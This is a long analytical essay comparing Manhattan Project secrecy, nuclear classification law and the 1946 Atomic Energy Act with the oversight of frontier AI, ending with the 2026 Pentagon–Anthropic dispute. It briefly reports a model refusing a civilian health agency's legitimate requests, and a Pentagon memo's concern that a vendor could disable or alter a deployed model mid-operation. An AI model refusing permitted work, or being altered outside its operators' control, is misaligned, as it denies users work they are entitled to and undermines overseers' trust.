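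Bush also wanted to keep the project from Congress because he doubted that any appropriations committee would believe an atomic bomb was more than science fiction. Wellerstein thinks Bush was probably right. This argument would apply even if every member of Congress could keep a secret. Bush was in effect arguing that officials should not let the elected branch decide because it would make the wrong decision. The bomb's success makes the argument look better than it did in 1942, when officials did not know whether any of the production methods would work.

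Keeping Congress out saved time as well as protecting the secret, so Groves did not have to choose between the two. Speed mattered more to him than strict security did. He considered Oppenheimer essential and ordered his security clearance in July 1943, even though an Army investigator had reported that Oppenheimer might still have links to the Communist Party.

However, secrecy kept information from legislators more effectively than from spies. Aftergood (2014) notes that the project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations. Soviet intelligence obtained detailed information about the bomb, while most of the legislators who voted to fund it did not know about it. Informing Congress would probably have led to more leaks, but excluding it did not make the project secure.

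The harm from excluding Congress is harder to measure. Some of the overrun came from the difficulty of the work, and some may have been waste, but Engel could not find out how much was waste. Congress also could not ask whether the project should continue once its target had changed from Germany to Japan.

Better access to the accounts would not have settled that last question. Engel was asking about land, roads and housing, and a full answer would have shown how much the Army had overpaid. He could have asked about the bomb's use only if somebody had told him the project was building a bomb. The few leaders who knew could have asked, but they had promised to keep discussion to a minimum.

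### Why the concealment worked

During the war, members of Congress had a strong reason to accept secrecy, and the War Department's budget was large enough to hide the bomb project. By Brookings' figures, the bomb took roughly 0.6 percent of the $3.3 trillion (in 1996 dollars) that the war cost the United States. The country spent more than three times as much on tanks as on the bomb. A vague line about speeding up production looked normal in such a budget.

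The arrangement also depended on trust in a few people. Truman agreed to leave Pasco alone without having seen what was there, and Rayburn's colleagues passed the appropriation on his assurance. Stimson and Marshall were respected by both parties, and few officials today could expect the same trust.

### Could a government hide an AGI project now?

A peacetime project would have far less room in the budget. Matching the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would take $122 billion a year, about an eighth of current defense spending. That is more than the entire intelligence budget, which was about $106 billion in fiscal 2024, including military intelligence. The government keeps the details of that budget secret but publishes the total, and hiding the project there would more than double the published figure.

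The purchases would be hard to hide as well. If 80 percent of the $122 billion went on Nvidia hardware, that spending would equal about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue at its mid-2026 rate. American accounting rules require public companies to disclose when a single customer provides 10 percent or more of their revenue, though they need not name the customer. Investors would notice a new buyer of that size. Outside researchers also track large data centers, whose power lines and cooling equipment are visible from the air.

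These obstacles can sometimes be avoided. American securities law lets the head of a national security agency, with the president's authority, excuse a company from some record-keeping rules when accurate records would reveal secrets. Privately held companies usually file no quarterly accounts. A government could also fund a smaller project, at perhaps $10 billion a year, from the classified budget without changing the published total much.

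A government could also hide only the project's purpose, as the War Department did. Oak Ridge was too big to conceal, but outsiders did not know what it made. A data center's purpose would be even easier to hide, because the building looks the same whether its chips are serving customers or training a secret model. A government could rent computing power from an existing firm under an ordinary-sounding contract, which would require no new site and seems much more realistic than concealing a facility the size of Oak Ridge.

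Edmondson found that many people in Congress think such a secret could not last today, because a member who knew it would want the attention from revealing it. She is less sure, because senior members of the intelligence and armed services committees tend to be discreet and most other members would never learn the secret. The law already lets the president limit advance notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders. So a modern administration might again be able to restrict knowledge to a very small group, if the sums were modest.

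### Oversight when Congress is not paying

As of October 2026, hidden appropriations are a secondary problem for frontier AI because firms, investors and customers pay for most of the work. If Congress refused to spend anything on AI, the firms would lose some government contracts but carry on. Engel could threaten to hold up the Manhattan Project's money, but no member of Congress could threaten a privately funded company in the same way.

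Legislators can still require companies to disclose what they are doing, and some states have started to. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

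That last duty is important because a company may use its most capable model for months before releasing it, and without such a rule officials might not know the model existed. Developers must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act protects employees responsible for safety if they warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger, whereas a worker at Oak Ridge with doubts about the project had no lawful way to take them to Congress.

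New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. These states can regulate companies based elsewhere that do business in the state, so a few legislatures can set rules for most of the industry.

Disclosure is a weaker check than an audit because the company chooses what to test and writes the account itself. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Under the 2025 act, large developers must explain how they use outside assessors, but they do not have to undergo an independent audit. The White House accord promises outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

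The California act also lets companies remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than a millionth of the valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking this autumn. The fine alone would hardly deter a company that expected to gain months on its rivals, though the bad publicity might. The act does not give officials a general power to stop a training run or a release over what a report contains.

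A congressional inquiry can go further into one company's affairs. A committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, and Congress can hold anyone who refuses in contempt. Committees investigating AI firms in 2026 could use this power to obtain internal test results, accident reports and messages between executives. Claiming that documents contain trade secrets does not automatically exempt a firm from handing them over. But a letter from a single member does not legally compel a response, and minority-party members usually need the majority's help to get a subpoena.

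Even a successful inquiry ends in a report or a proposed law. The committee can embarrass a company and refer possible crimes to prosecutors, but it can't order the company to delay a model. It must also have a legitimate legislative purpose, and a company can spend months arguing in court that a demand is too broad. In that time, the industry may release several new models.

If the government took over the leading AI projects, Congress would have to provide the money, and members could refuse it or attach conditions. But the state laws would probably stop applying, since states generally cannot regulate federal operations. The administration could also classify the test results that companies now have to report, and most members might then depend on what a few colleagues were allowed to tell them, as they did in 1944.

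## Born-secret nuclear knowledge and the spread of AI research

The Manhattan Project's cost was easier to hide than how a bomb worked, because much of the physics was already in print. The United States tried to hide the science anyway, first through an informal agreement among physicists, then through Army rules, and from 1946 through a law that automatically made new nuclear knowledge secret. The main history of these efforts is Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data* (2021), named after the legal category that Congress created. Some people now want similar secrecy for AGI research.

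### Physicists who withheld their own papers

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split uranium atoms by bombarding them with neutrons. Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, saw that if each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more atoms, which might make a bomb possible. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Fermi answered "Nuts!" when Szilard suggested this to him at Columbia University.

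On February 2, 1939, Szilard wrote to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot. As he recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, he proposed that physicists in England, France and America discuss the neutrons released in uranium fission only in private. By the end of March, he and his friends had a fuller plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists agreed to the plan.

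Joliot refused because his team doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement and feared losing the money to develop nuclear power if rivals published first. Smyth's official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes the refusal to a letter sent to an American journal before all the Americans had joined. Weart, who had the telegrams, gives a better explanation. An American press release had wrongly described the French discovery as confirming earlier American work, so Joliot's group thought that the secret was out and that others were getting the credit. On April 22 the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

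In 1940, after war had broken out in Europe, physicists tried again to withhold results and succeeded. The most valuable was Fermi and Herbert Anderson's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that graphite, a form of carbon, would work in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but he kept quiet after a senior colleague, George Pegram, asked him too. German scientists later measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

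Louis Turner of Princeton also delayed a paper predicting that a reactor could make a new element, later named plutonium, whose atoms would split like those of uranium-235. But that June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who described the first step of the process without noticing its connection with fission. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, set up a committee that read fission papers before journals printed them. The scheme was voluntary, and Breit expected withheld papers to appear eventually with their original dates. APS News (2024) describes letters in which three leading physicists debated when to publish them.

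Weart thinks the war might have gone differently if Fermi had published the carbon result. He may be right, but Germany also lacked the factories. The silence also gave information away, because physicists in Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union noticed that their American colleagues had vanished from the journals and guessed why, as Windows on Theory's *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* points out.

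### Compartments and the Smyth Report

Quist shows in *Security Classification of Information* that civilian scientists adopted compartmentalization before Groves, who is famous for it. The rule is that each person should know only what the job requires. Bush's research committee used it in 1940 to convince the Army and Navy that professors could keep secrets. Groves then applied it throughout the Manhattan Project, where it significantly delayed the work at least once. It also allegedly came close to causing an accidental chain reaction at the Y-12 plant, since people who do not know what a material is for can't easily judge when it is dangerous.

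On August 11, 1945, two days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government published a general account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Wellerstein, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, calls it "one of the more improbable things to come out of World War II." Smyth and Richard Tolman, an adviser to Groves, had drawn up rules for what it could contain. Quist explains that each piece of information had to meet at least one condition in each of three pairs:

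- It was important for understanding the project, or it was of real scientific interest.
- Competent scientists already knew it, or they could work it out from what they knew and the fact that the project had succeeded.
- It had no real bearing on making bombs, or about 15 people in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover it within a year.

These rules favored physics, because physicists around the world already understood chain reactions and critical mass. Wellerstein notes that Smyth's book left out the harder chemistry, metallurgy and engineering. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* calls the book "brilliantly misleading" for this reason. That may overstate Smyth's cunning, since anyone who applied the rules honestly would have produced a book mostly about physics.

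In his foreword to the report, Groves also warned that anyone who revealed more without permission faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act. Physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who had not worked on the bomb studied the report in seminars and wrote their own book. They submitted it in 1946, but security concerns delayed it until 1948, and they agreed to drop their discussion of implosion, according to a reader's letter in Princeton Alumni Weekly.

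### What "born secret" means

The scientists who advised Groves on what to release doubted that secrecy could last. In November 1945 a committee under Tolman accepted that there were probably good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but it expected the same policy to weaken the country "disastrously" over about twenty years. A later group of reviewers told Groves that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information."

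Congress was more worried about spies. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, in December 1945, would have restricted related technical information but not basic science, but nobody could find a workable way to separate the two. Then news broke of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada. The Atomic Energy Act, which became law on August 1, 1946, created a category called Restricted Data, which covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power. Only the new Atomic Energy Commission could release such data, and only if it decided publication would not harm the country's defense.

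Presidents set the rules for ordinary secrets by executive order, and a document becomes classified only when an authorized official decides that it should be. No matter who produces it, information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, which is why people call it "born secret" or "born classified."

Suppose a physicist with no government ties worked out a new bomb design at home. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the notes would be Restricted Data as soon as the physicist wrote them, and showing them to a colleague could be a crime. By contrast, President Carter's 1978 order on classification let officials classify such notes only if the government acquired a property interest in them, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). President Obama's 2009 order likewise covered only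 information that the government owned, controlled or had commissioned.

### The *Progressive* case

The best-known test of this law came in 1979. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021) recounts how Howard Morland, a journalist with little training in physics, worked out the design of the hydrogen bomb by interviewing weapons scientists and reading encyclopedia articles. The magazine *The Progressive* sent his article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department replied that the article contained Restricted Data, and when the magazine said it would publish anyway, the government sued.

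The government argued that even Morland's original work was secret. According to a brief quoted in the New York Law Journal, Congress wanted officials to have time to assess new information before anyone released it. The magazine replied that the information was already public and that the First Amendment forbids prior restraint, an order that stops publication in advance.

Warren (1979), the judge in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, sided with the government. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base and a team of skilled scientists. But he thought the article could save a medium-sized country from pursuing designs that do not work. Only five countries then had the hydrogen bomb, 26 years after the first American success. He distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, the classified history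 of the Vietnam War that newspapers had won the right to print in 1971, because that study was historical and no specific statute had forbidden its publication.

Warren's main argument was the "disparity of risk" between wrongly stopping the article, which a later court could correct, and wrongly allowing it, which might result in nuclear war. The argument is powerful but has no obvious limit. Warren did not estimate how likely publication was to lead to a war, and almost any restriction looks justified when a judge compares a definite but repairable loss with a catastrophe of unknown probability. The lawsuit also had a practical drawback, since any foreign government could infer from it that Morland's article was worth reading.

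Warren issued the injunction in March, after offering the two sides mediation. In September the *Madison Press Connection* printed a letter containing similar information, and the Justice Department gave up the next day, as The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, the injunction ended and the magazine published the article that November.

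No higher court ever decided whether the government may suppress privately developed nuclear information. The law remains in force, but its application to people who have never had access to government secrets is uncertain. Some later changes to nuclear secrecy came from inside the government. Secrecy News (2021) calls the Openness Initiative, which Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary led from 1993 to 1997, the biggest break in nuclear secrecy since the Smyth Report. It says Wellerstein gives the initiative too little attention compared with outsiders such as Morland.

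### What secrecy stopped

Wartime secrecy kept the bomb a surprise to Japan and probably denied Germany some useful results, but it failed against the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, passed the Soviets detailed information. Compartmentalization did little to prevent this because he needed much of that information for his job. The Soviets tested their first bomb on August 29, 1949, just over four years after the first American test. Windows on Theory reports that Richard Rhodes, a historian of the bomb, estimates that spying saved them about two years. If so, perfect secrecy might have delayed the Soviet bomb until about 1951.

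Some of the most useful information was impossible to conceal. Quist calls the bombing of Hiroshima the first declassification, because it proved that a uranium bomb worked. The bombing of Nagasaki then showed that a plutonium bomb worked too. Stalin had approved a Soviet project in 1942, but he greatly increased its resources only after Hiroshima.

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although the basic principles have been public for 81 years. This is largely because fissile material is scarce. Even with Fuchs's information, the Soviets had to build their own large, conspicuous plants to produce fissile material, so secrecy about design was never the only barrier to the spread of the bomb.

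### Chips in place of uranium

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material, and this is the only similarity that Klyman and Piliero accept. They estimate that the United States and China together have more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. The chip supply chain also depends on a few companies. Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced ones with machines from ASML, a Dutch company.

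AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that even this supply is too hard to control. Smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of restricted Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese companies have a strong commercial reason to learn to make their own. The article concludes that export controls can delay other countries but can't stop them. This is convincing as a long-term forecast. In the short term, smuggling enough chips for a cluster of hundreds of thousands is much harder than smuggling enough for a small laboratory, so controls can still slow the most expensive projects.

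Another weakness, according to Klyman and Piliero, is that peaceful and harmful uses of chips and models cannot be separated the way they can in nuclear technology. A country can run a nuclear power plant without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors can allow one and forbid the other. But the same AI system might help one chemist design a drug and another make a nerve agent.

The computing needed for a given ability also falls over time, whereas the plutonium needed for a given bomb design has a physical minimum. Suppose better methods halve the computing a model needs each year, and chips deliver 30 percent more computing per dollar each year, as Berg and Ho assumed. The cost then falls by a factor of 2.6 a year, so a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $57 million in three years ($1 billion ÷ 2.6³). The halving rate is only illustrative, but the cost would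 keep falling with any steady improvement. Limits on chips can keep the newest abilities scarce for a while, but older abilities spread even if the limits hold.

### Ideas, know-how and weights

Secrecy in AI could protect the general ideas behind a model, the engineering know-how needed to build it, or the finished weights.

Ideas are the hardest to protect. Szilard's plan would have had to start before Google published the transformer in 2017 to keep it from rivals. Chessen and Martell call the spread of this technology since then "rapid and irreversible." They expect that attempts to restrict knowledge about AGI would probably fail and would also slow American progress. Even an unpublished idea can spread once a product shows rivals that it works and is worth the effort, as Hiroshima did for the atomic bomb. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to work through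 problems at length before answering, without publishing the details of its training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had similar abilities, along with its weights and a paper describing its method.

Know-how includes which data to use, how to keep a huge training run from failing, and which promising experiments failed. It resembles the chemistry and metallurgy that Smyth left out. Firms now guard it closely. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, the hardware and the training method, citing competition and safety. Aschenbrenner argues that such secrets can be worth as much as a cluster ten times larger, and wants firms to protect them far better. Warren's point about blind alleys supports him, because a list of failed experiments could save a rival months of work.

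But know-how is mostly in people's heads, and AI researchers often change employers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example. California, where many of the leading firms are based, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Trade secret law forbids departing employees to take documents or use confidential methods, but they can't forget which approaches failed. Groves rarely had this problem, because his engineers had no competing bomb project to join.

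Weights are the easiest to define and the most damaging to lose, since a thief who has them can skip training. Far fewer people need access to the complete file than need to understand how the firm made it. The file's size also makes it harder to steal. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, take up a terabyte. If the firm capped the data leaving its servers at one megabyte a second, copying the weights out would take more than 11 days, long enough for a guard to notice. A trusted employee with physical access might get around the cap. Once outsiders hold copies, the weights have little protection. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum.

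A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything from the firm's servers. In a technique called distillation, it sends the model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. In early 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used its models this way. Nuclear weapons offer only a faint parallel. The British physicist G. I. Taylor calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, but he could not have learned to build the bomb from a photograph. An AI firm that sells access to its model continually gives customers, and competitors posing as customers, new evidence about it.

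Many developers let anyone download their models' weights. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that such open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The Soviet Union, even with excellent spies, took about four years to match the first American bomb. The comparison is rough, because the Soviets had to build an industry to reach a fixed target, while open-weight developers are following a moving one with hardware they can buy. The four-month figure could also understate the gap, since outsiders can't test models that firms haven't released. But even if the real lag were a year, keeping one firm's weights secret would only briefly keep that level of ability from the public.

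Developers cannot take back a model's weights once they have released them, and Klyman and Piliero note that users can cheaply remove the model's safeguards by training it further on harmful examples. Protecting closed weights is therefore most useful for abilities that open models do not yet have. Delaying the spread of those abilities by a few months could matter a great deal if defenders used the time to fix the software flaws that a new model can find, but much less otherwise.

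### Could the government classify AI research?

The government could classify AI work that it pays for, and if it took over a firm's most advanced project, it could classify nearly everything new. Its powers over private research are weaker, because the ordinary classification system does not cover research in which the government has no stake.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private inventors, but it works through patent applications. If a defense agency decides that publishing an application would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The House committee found that more than 4,000 of these orders were in force at any given time between 1959 and 1979, and that no court had ever reviewed whether one was appropriate. An AI firm could usually avoid the law by not applying for a patent, as firms that treat their training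 methods as trade secrets already do.

Export law offers a narrower tool. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule exempted published weights and didn't cover research papers, so it would have been much less intrusive than a born-secret law. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply.

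Congress would need a new statute to make privately funded AI research secret from birth, and defining the research it covered would be very hard. McMahon's drafters could not separate nuclear science from nuclear technique, even though only a few specialists worked on either. AI research overlaps with statistics, chip design and ordinary programming. A narrow definition could miss the next important training method, while one broad enough to include it would also cover the work of thousands of university researchers, who might not know they had broken the law.

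The First Amendment would be another obstacle. A federal appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the amendment protects computer source code, and research papers have an even stronger claim to protection. Whether weights count as speech is less clear, since they are long lists of numbers that people can't read. The government might still win a case about a model that gave reliable instructions for a biological weapon, because that danger resembles the one that persuaded Warren. It would have more trouble suppressing a paper on making training cheaper, because cheaper training has mostly harmless uses.

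Secrecy would also cause practical problems. Many researchers at American AI firms are foreign citizens, who normally can't get security clearances. A strict rule would send some of them to competitors abroad, much as a ban on refugees would have kept Fermi out of the Manhattan Project. Outside scientists could no longer check claims about a model's safety, and compartments inside a firm could keep its safety staff from learning what another team was training. Similar compartments contributed to the reported near-accident at Y-12.

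Congress could instead require firms to guard the weights of their most capable closed models, as regulators already require private companies to guard nuclear material. Researchers could keep publishing, and the government would not have to decide which ideas were dangerous. Such a law would help prevent theft, but it would not affect developers who release their weights on purpose.

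## Civilian or military control: the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

When Japan surrendered in August 1945, the Army still ran Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos under wartime powers. Scientists were leaving, and Groves could not plan far ahead because nobody knew which agency would be in charge a year later. Congress debated who should run the program from October 1945 until July 1946, then put it under civilian control. Making bombs remained the program's main work for much of the next decade.

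### The War Department's bill

Two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, had drafted a bill before the bombing of Hiroshima. Representative Andrew May of Kentucky and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado introduced a version of it on October 3, 1945, the day President Truman asked Congress for a law on atomic energy. The May-Johnson bill proposed a commission of nine part-time members, who would choose a full-time administrator to run its operations. Serving military officers could sit on the commission or be its administrator. The commission would have had broad power over nuclear research, and people who broke its security rules could have gone to prison for years.

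Critics said the bill would keep the Army in control. The bill allowed Army control but did not require it. Its supporters included civilians such as Bush and Conant, who thought a part-time commission would attract distinguished people. But nothing in the bill would have stopped a president or commission that preferred officers from appointing them. The commission, rather than the president, would also have chosen the administrator, so voters would have had little influence over the most powerful official.

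May made things worse by trying to finish the hearings in one day, with only supporters as witnesses. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence backed the bill because they wanted a law quickly. Many of the younger scientists who had worked for them were furious.

### How McMahon's bill won

Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos had already formed local associations, and in November they combined these into what became the Federation of American Scientists. They had almost no political experience, but legislators wanted to meet the people who had built the bomb. The scientists argued that military secrecy would drive researchers out of the field, and that officers would treat atomic energy mainly as a weapon despite its many peaceful uses.

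The Senate set up a special committee on atomic energy and made Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, its chairman. McMahon hired a lawyer, James Newman, to help write a new bill, and the physicist Edward Condon taught the senators some nuclear physics. McMahon introduced the bill on December 20. It proposed five full-time commissioners who could hold no other job, which in practice excluded serving military officers.

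Truman at first accepted the War Department's bill, but his advisers persuaded him that it gave the president too little control, and he let it die in the House. By early February 1946 he had told McMahon publicly that only civilians should sit on the commission.

That same month, news broke that a Soviet spy ring had been operating in Canada. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected the previous September with documents about the ring. One of the spies was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had visited the project's Chicago laboratory. The case gave the supporters of military control a second chance, although it was not evidence that civilians kept secrets less well than soldiers, since the Army had been in charge of security at the time.

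In March Senator Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan proposed a military board that could review any of the commission's work it considered relevant to "the common defense and security." McMahon's committee approved the amendment, with only McMahon voting against it. Scientists and many newspapers protested that a board with such broad powers could interfere in everything. In April Vandenberg accepted a narrower version, which limited the board to "military applications" of atomic energy. The House later tried to reserve a place on the commission for an officer, but the final text left this out. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946.

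### What the Act did

The Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army on January 1, 1947. The president appointed its five commissioners with the Senate's consent. David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, became its first chairman. A joint committee of both houses of Congress supervised the commission, whereas during the war only a few members of Congress had known what they were paying for.

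The act gave the armed forces a Military Liaison Committee. The commission had to consult it about making, storing and using bombs, and about how much fissile material to set aside for weapons research. If the committee objected to a decision, it could take the matter to the secretary of war or the secretary of the navy, who could take it to the president. The head of the commission's weapons division also had to be a military officer.

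The Act put atomic energy under more complete state control than almost any other industry in American history, and its ownership rules were the most radical part. The commission owned all fissile material in the country and every plant that could make it in useful amounts, except small research facilities. This effectively ruled out private nuclear power, because a reactor makes plutonium as it runs. Nobody could patent an invention that was useful only in atomic weapons, and the Restricted Data rules made the related knowledge secret.

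### A civilian agency that made bombs

Civilians led the commission and gave the orders. It also had physical custody of the bombs at first. When the military asked for them in 1948, Truman refused, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. He handed over a small number in 1951, during the Korean War, and by about 1960 the armed forces held most of the stockpile.

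Although the commission was civilian, it made the explosive material for all US nuclear weapons, whose number grew from about 300 in 1950 to more than 18,000 in 1960. Its first full-scale power plant did not open until the end of 1957. In effect, the armed forces said how many bombs they needed, the president approved the number, and the commission supplied them.

Civilian leadership sometimes produced different advice. In October 1949, after the first Soviet test, the commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a rush to build the hydrogen bomb, and the commissioners opposed it by three votes to two. A board of officers would probably not have opposed it. But Truman ordered the work to proceed in January 1950. The Act put civilians in charge of the plants and in a position to argue with the generals, but what the plants made depended mostly on the rivalry with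 the Soviet Union.

### Private reactors after 1954

By the early 1950s, electricity companies and manufacturers wanted to build reactors, and President Eisenhower wanted to show the world a peaceful use for the atom. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private firms own and run reactors under a license from the commission. They could also patent civilian inventions and apply for access to some secret information. The government still owned the fuel and leased it to them until a 1964 law allowed private ownership.

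Companies remained cautious because an accident could have bankrupted them. In 1957 Congress limited their liability and promised up to $500 million of public money for damages beyond what insurers would cover. The commission paid for the reactor at the first full-scale plant, in Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The reactor's design came from the Navy's work on nuclear propulsion.

The new law gave the commission the conflicting jobs of helping the nuclear industry grow and deciding whether the industry's reactors were safe. Critics came to believe that the first job was interfering with the second, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave reactor licensing to a separate regulator.

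### The same model for offices and armies

AI has developed in the opposite order. Companies built it and sold it to the public, and the government has since become a customer, a possible shareholder and, through the White House accord, a kind of supervisor. The October column in Mint adds that Washington understood the exact nature of the nuclear science it controlled. Most of the people who understand the newest AI systems work for the companies. In 1946 Congress only had to transfer plants from one part of the government to another, but to do the same with AI it would have to take the systems from their owners and decide what should happen to the customers.

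Nuclear energy also had both civilian and military uses, as the Navy's part in Shippingport shows. But inspectors can recognize military use by how far the uranium is enriched, since most power reactors use less than 5 percent uranium-235 and bombs generally need about 90 percent. Vandenberg's compromise also relied on a recognizable boundary between civilian and military uses, since a committee limited to military applications had no obvious role in a cancer clinic that used radioactive isotopes.

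A language model has no such boundary. It can use the same skill and the same chips to summarize a contract for an office worker, a patient's notes for a hospital and intercepted messages for an intelligence agency. A modern liaison committee with a right to be consulted on "military applications" could therefore claim an interest in almost any improvement to a general model.

Developers can still make a separate version for the armed forces. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic has supplied "Claude Gov," a set of models for national security users, since March 2025. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful requests and sometimes block them. The government version only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Its terms of use allow work such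 as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis.

The differences between the two versions come from training, software and contracts, which a company can change much more easily than it could change an enrichment plant. They also do not match the line between civilian and military work very well. A safeguard against making biological weapons can easily hinder work to stop an epidemic. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, found that the commercial version refused some of its requests, and Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix this.

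### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The 1946 argument over who should control atomic energy was between soldiers and civilian officials, but in 2026 a company also claimed a say in how the armed forces could use its product.

Anthropic had been on good terms with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of checks. In July 2025 they signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

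Dario Amodei gave a different reason for each. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to be trusted with lethal force on its own. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address," so a promise to obey the law would not be enough protection. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on February 24, he called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

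Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving agencies such as the Defense Department up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defense.

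Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, gave the official reasons in a four-page memorandum dated March 2. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a military operation, and that it had demanded a role in approving operations. Explaining the second charge later, he said Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the department telephoned for permission. A commander could reasonably find that offer alarming. But on March 4, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said they were "very close here."

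### Two courts and two laws

The department had used two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on March 9. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes an early order in the second case, which concerns a 2018 procurement law.

| | California case | Washington, D.C., case |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | A label under a military procurement law, and the wider bans that Trump and Hegseth announced | A label under the 2018 law |
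| Result | August 27: mostly for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Main reason | The government was punishing a critic | The Pentagon had a reasonable fear about how Anthropic designs Claude |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The government had backed away from its claim about a backdoor, which left mainly its statement that it could not trust a company that criticized it in the press. Lin ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation. She permanently blocked it, as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reported, but held that the department could still choose another supplier.

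The judges in Washington were more willing to defer to the Pentagon. In April they refused to suspend the label while the case went on. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military technology during an armed conflict. Judge Warren had compared risks similarly when he stopped the *Progressive* article, although the April ruling was only interim.

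The September ruling focused on Claude's design. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and might do so in ways that stop it from doing tasks the department considers necessary. According to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that its motives were irrelevant under this law. They said they had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the California case.

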